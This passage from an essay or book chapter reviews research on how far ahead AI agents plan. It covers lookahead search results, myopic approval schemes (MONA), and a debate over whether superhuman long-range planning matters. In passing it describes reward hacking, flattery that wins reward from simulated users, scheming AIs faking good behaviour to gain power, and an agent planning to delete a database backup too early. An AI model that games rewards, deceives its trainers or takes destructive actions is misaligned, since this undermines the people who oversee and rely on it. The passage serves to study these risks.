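The questions required the model to move through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "born in" or "wrote" connect people, places and things. For example, a question might name a novel and ask which river runs through the town where its author was born. The link to the novel's setting looks promising because it leads to a place, but it's the wrong town. The only path to the answer starts with the link to the author, which has nothing to do with rivers.

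Every question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a model's failure. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing.

- The one-step method scores each available link by how good it looks now and follows the best.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths instead of one, but ranks them by adding up the same step-by-step scores.
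- Lookahead follows each link for two steps before deciding which to take.
- FLARE, the team's own method, simulates 16 courses of up to three steps, asks a language model to compare them, and uses the verdicts to rate the first step of each. It takes one step, then plans again from the new position.

The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models and two existing graph-search programs. CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are question sets. Most WebQSP questions need only one or two links, while CWQ questions typically need two to four.

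| | One step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Reached the answer after a first mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points. As questions needed more links, accuracy fell quickly for the one-step method and beam search but more slowly for lookahead, so the gap widened.

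The traps explain much of this. A trap is a first step that scores among the best available but puts the answer out of reach or much further away. Wang and colleagues identified the traps from the graph, before any model had tried the question, and used only questions that also offered a safe first step. The one-step method chose a trap more than half the time. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to begin with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced into a trap.

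Beam search fell into traps more often than the one-step method did, although it considered more paths. Extra breadth doesn't help if the system uses the same short-sighted score to decide which paths to keep. Suppose nine links score 1 and lead nowhere, and the only useful link scores 0. A search that keeps eight paths will keep eight useless ones and drop the useful one before following it.

A little lookahead also has limits. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that counts only the next k rewards, in a task of H steps, can in the worst case fall short of the best possible total by at least

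R · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps with rewards of up to 1 point, a system that counts two rewards ahead can lose 6 points. One that counts four ahead can lose 4, and one that counts nine ahead can still lose 2. The worst case is a task that always puts the reward one step past the point where the system stops looking.

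These results come from limiting search depth while a system is running, with no change to the optimization horizon and no approver. The step scores measured how relevant a link looked, whereas a MONA approver would judge how useful it seemed for the rest of the task. An approver who knows that authors have birthplaces would send the agent to the author without searching. The 55.6% is therefore closer to a measure of how much a short horizon hurts performance when nobody supplies foresight. An approver with poor foresight could still leave an agent nearly useless. In Heath's repackaged grid puzzle, for example, the best agent with a learned approver behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts after very short training.

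### Looking far and committing briefly

Wang and colleagues also tested their methods on household chores in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Some sensible-looking actions led to dead ends that no later action could undo. An agent that chose one action at a time completed 61.3% of the tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained with RL and allowed to reason before acting completed 77.4%. It had acquired much of its foresight in training, like the chess program that played without searching.

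Another comparison from the same test is more encouraging for short proposals. An agent that searched ahead and then committed to its whole plan completed 73.5% of the tasks. FLARE, which committed only to its next action and then planned again, completed about four percentage points more. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of committing briefly. But Wang and colleagues give a good reason to commit briefly when a system's judgement of a plan is unreliable. Carrying out the whole plan carries an early mistake through to the end, while replanning after every action gives the system a chance to correct it.

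Limiting a system to proposing one step at a time could therefore reduce its performance very little, as long as it is allowed to look further ahead when choosing that step. The limit would also give the approver a regular opportunity to intervene, but it would not prevent the system from pursuing a long plan.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, are old. Newer models often reason at length before they act, but they still have trouble with long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude models at web browsing, operating-system work, database queries and simulated robot manipulation. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way and measured length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, for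 example. Performance fell as the tasks got longer, and in the robot simulation an agent that reliably moved one cube could fail completely at a task with three steps in a row.

Agents failed partly because they planned poorly and partly because they forgot earlier instructions, which happened more often in longer tasks. A person who approves each step could catch some of these failures. One agent in the study, asked to move a database, planned to delete the backup before it had finished copying the data. An attentive approver would have stopped it. So short steps can recover some performance as well as lose it, if the approver keeps track of the whole task, which the relay programmers could not do in ten-minute turns.

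### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

In conversation, the choice between a short and a long horizon comes up as soon as a user makes a vague request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a speech may not mention that it is for a funeral. If developers reward the chatbot for how good its next reply looks, it will tend to write the speech right away. Asking about the occasion first looks less impressive but saves the user from repeatedly rewriting the speech.

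Wu, Galley and colleagues tried to reward such questions in *CollabLLM*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times. The system scores each simulated conversation on, among other things, the quality of the result and the effort required of the user. The reply's reward is the average score.

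The team tested the approach on writing documents, programming and mathematics problems. Chatbots trained this way did better than those trained on the next reply alone, and they asked more useful questions. In a user study, people who wrote documents with the chatbot's help were more satisfied with it and spent less time on the task. Ordinary chatbot training, which rewards one reply at a time, therefore appears to make chatbots less helpful in ways that users notice.

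*CollabLLM* bases its rewards on the outcomes of simulated conversations in which the chatbot itself takes part. Approval based on letting the agent finish the task in a simulator loses most of MONA's safety benefit. For example, early flattery earns a reward if it makes the simulated user easier to please later. The risk is modest for a chatbot that only helps to write a document, and greater for one that can also act on the user's accounts.

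A MONA approver might get some of the same benefit without simulation. A person reading the request for a speech can see that it leaves out the occasion, and can reward the model for asking about it. The experiment included no such approver, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on simulating the conversations. Simulation probably helps most where the effects of a reply are hard to foresee, but a developer would also find it hardest in those cases to check that the simulated user behaves like a real one.

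### Tasks that need little lookahead

Some tasks that seem to require a long horizon do not. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked how far ahead an agent has to look to find the best next action. They considered an agent that tries every sequence of actions for a few steps, then plays at random to the end many times from each position it reaches. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps the agent has to search exhaustively for this procedure to pick the right action.

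Suppose a maze has two doors. An agent that wanders at random reaches the exit 20% of the time after taking the left door and 5% of the time after taking the right. If the left door is also the better choice for someone who knows the maze, the effective horizon is one step, however many turns the maze contains. But if the right door leads to treasure through one exact sequence of ten turns, random wandering will almost never find it, and the agent has to look much further ahead.

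In many of the games and other standard tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues examined, a very short lookahead was enough. The action that did best when followed by random play was often also the best when followed by perfect play. Popular RL algorithms tended to succeed on these tasks and struggle on the others. Many of those successes may therefore have required little long-range planning, even if they seemed to depend on it.

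This doesn't mean that an agent could do these tasks by counting only its immediate reward, because the random play continues to the end of the task and the agent learns the real score. A short search that ends in a far-sighted estimate resembles MONA, but MONA rules out estimates based on real outcomes.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park and colleagues, 2025) found that a long horizon can hinder learning. The researchers trained simulated agents on recorded attempts at long, complicated tasks, using far more data than usual. Standard algorithms stopped improving well before they mastered the hardest tasks. These algorithms estimate the value of each position from their estimate for the next one, so small errors build up over a long task. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates, for example by treating several steps as one or setting intermediate goals, made better use of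 the extra data.

But the agents were still trying to maximize reward over the whole task. If a 1,000-step task is split into 20 stretches of 50 steps, learning has to pass through 20 estimates instead of 1,000, but a reward at the end can still reinforce an action at the beginning. This makes training easier but leaves the incentive for multi-step reward hacking in place. The result still suggests that a developer who breaks a task into well-chosen parts may lose less performance than its length implies.

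### Whether long plans pay in the real world

In Go and graph search, a move has the same effect every time, so a program can examine its consequences as far ahead as its computing power allows. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the real world is too chaotic for this kind of planning to help much.

They use "short-term" for work that someone can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A ten-year company strategy is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. By this definition, a short-term task can involve a lot of planning, as winning a chess game does. The definition resembles MONA's advice to choose the largest step that people can evaluate accurately.

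Barak and Edelman compare planning with weather forecasting. More data and computing power have greatly improved forecasts for the next few days, but beyond a certain point even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are like this, a superhuman planner would have a large advantage when planning days or weeks ahead, but very little when planning a decade ahead.

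Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, the other run by an AI. The advisers explain each recommendation, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms the person can follow. The AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that works only because every possible reply has an answer, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the AI-run firm to have little advantage, if any. If they are right, people who insist on short proposals they understand will give up very little.

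Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is suggestive at best. Among Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, those who later ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and those who became doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that quick information processing matters less in jobs with long horizons. If it were the key to leadership, they say, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

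But medical schools select for test scores and company boards mostly don't, which could produce the same figures even if intelligence were very useful in running a company. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying so much for executives would probably have noticed if it were. The comparison also covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show what a company would gain from a leader who remembers every contract and can study a thousand options overnight.

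One reader objected under the essay that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy with a decisive advantage, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. Another doubted that scientists and engineers pursue only short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that his approach would succeed until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An approver who wanted each paper to bring a proof visibly closer might have ended the programme early.

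Unpredictability is also less of an obstacle for a planner that keeps revising its plans. A ship's captain can cross an ocean without a month-long weather forecast by keeping the destination in mind and changing course as storms appear. FLARE works this way on a small scale. An AI chief executive could do the same with a ten-year goal, and its advantage would come from thousands of good adjustments rather than a brilliant initial plan. A person with good AI advisers could do this too, though more slowly, so the AI's advantage over that person would depend partly on how much speed matters.

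Part of the essay rests on the state of AI in 2022, when Barak and Edelman could say that RL had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They argued that it would be hard to extend because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely get there while it is still learning. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent gets through ten steps about 35% of the time and fifty steps about 0.5% of the time. Despite this difficulty, developers now commonly use multi-step RL to train language-model agents.

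### Protective work that people cannot plan themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated caution about advanced AI, have argued nearly the opposite of what Barak and Edelman argue. They think somebody will have to stop every other developer in the world from building a dangerous AI, and that this may require a project so large and difficult that only a superhuman long-range planner could carry it out. If so, limiting AI to a short horizon would leave people unable to protect themselves.

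Joe Carlsmith answers this argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He gives it some weight, but less than its proponents do. He points out that much safety research consists of short tasks that people can check, such as finding bugs in a program, running brief experiments or trying to break into a system. An AI could help with all of these without any long-term goal.

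For projects that people couldn't plan themselves, he relies on the difference between producing a plan and checking one. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how, so she asks an AI for the next steps. The AI aims only to maximize the reward she gives for its immediate answer, and it can't seize control of that reward. If she can recognize good steps, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to propose steps that would lead to the billion dollars. It has to think about the distant future to find them, even though it aims only for the immediate reward.

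If she can't recognize good steps, Carlsmith expects her to get plans that look good but don't work. That is disappointing but less dangerous than plans that secretly help the AI take over. The plans could still be harmful, for example if she can't tell which are legal.

Move 37 is an awkward case for this reply, because the experts watching AlphaGo could not check the move when it mattered. Some steps towards the billion dollars might be equally hard to check. A longer explanation from the AI, a team of specialists, or lessons like those the grandmasters received might help. In a large protective project, an error could be irreversible, so waiting to see how a step turns out would not be acceptable. Most of the people who tested Claude Code approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that checking can fail even when it is easy.

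Carlsmith himself lists further doubts. Developers may not be able to produce an AI that cares only about the short term. Somebody could turn a powerful short-term planner into a long-term one with little effort, for instance by running it repeatedly with a fixed goal. And people who train an AI directly on long-term results might get better ones.

Carlsmith, like Barak and Edelman, thinks that a person with short-horizon assistants could achieve a lot over a long period. Barak and Edelman believe the difficulty of predicting the future limits every planner, so little is lost by leaving strategy to people. Carlsmith thinks superhuman foresight may be valuable, but he expects approvers to be able to draw on it. Evidence that long-range planning works well would weaken Barak and Edelman's argument but not Carlsmith's, as long as approvers can recognize good advice.

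### The demand for long tasks

Companies are unlikely to wait for this dispute to end before training AI on long-term goals. Carlsmith expects strong pressure to do so because people have long-term goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible over the coming year. Even training an AI to be harmless involves the distant future, since a developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb whether it will go off tomorrow or in ten years.

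AI systems can already do long tasks. METR, which tests advanced AI, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A customer who can hand over two days' work has little reason to prefer an assistant that stops for approval every ten minutes.

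METR's "time horizon", however, measures the length of a task, not how many steps of future reward counted in training. A model trained one step at a time could in principle complete a two-day task if its approvers had rewarded the right steps. Customers want the finished work and mostly don't care how the developer trained the model.

Approval is expensive for the developer. When success means that a program runs, one automatic test at the end can provide the reward for an attempt of 1,000 actions. If approval is required after every 100 actions, each attempt needs ten judgements, and training may involve millions of attempts. A model that imitates the approver could make most of these judgements, but the company will still bear the extra cost alone, while any reduction in the danger from undetected hacks will also benefit its competitors.
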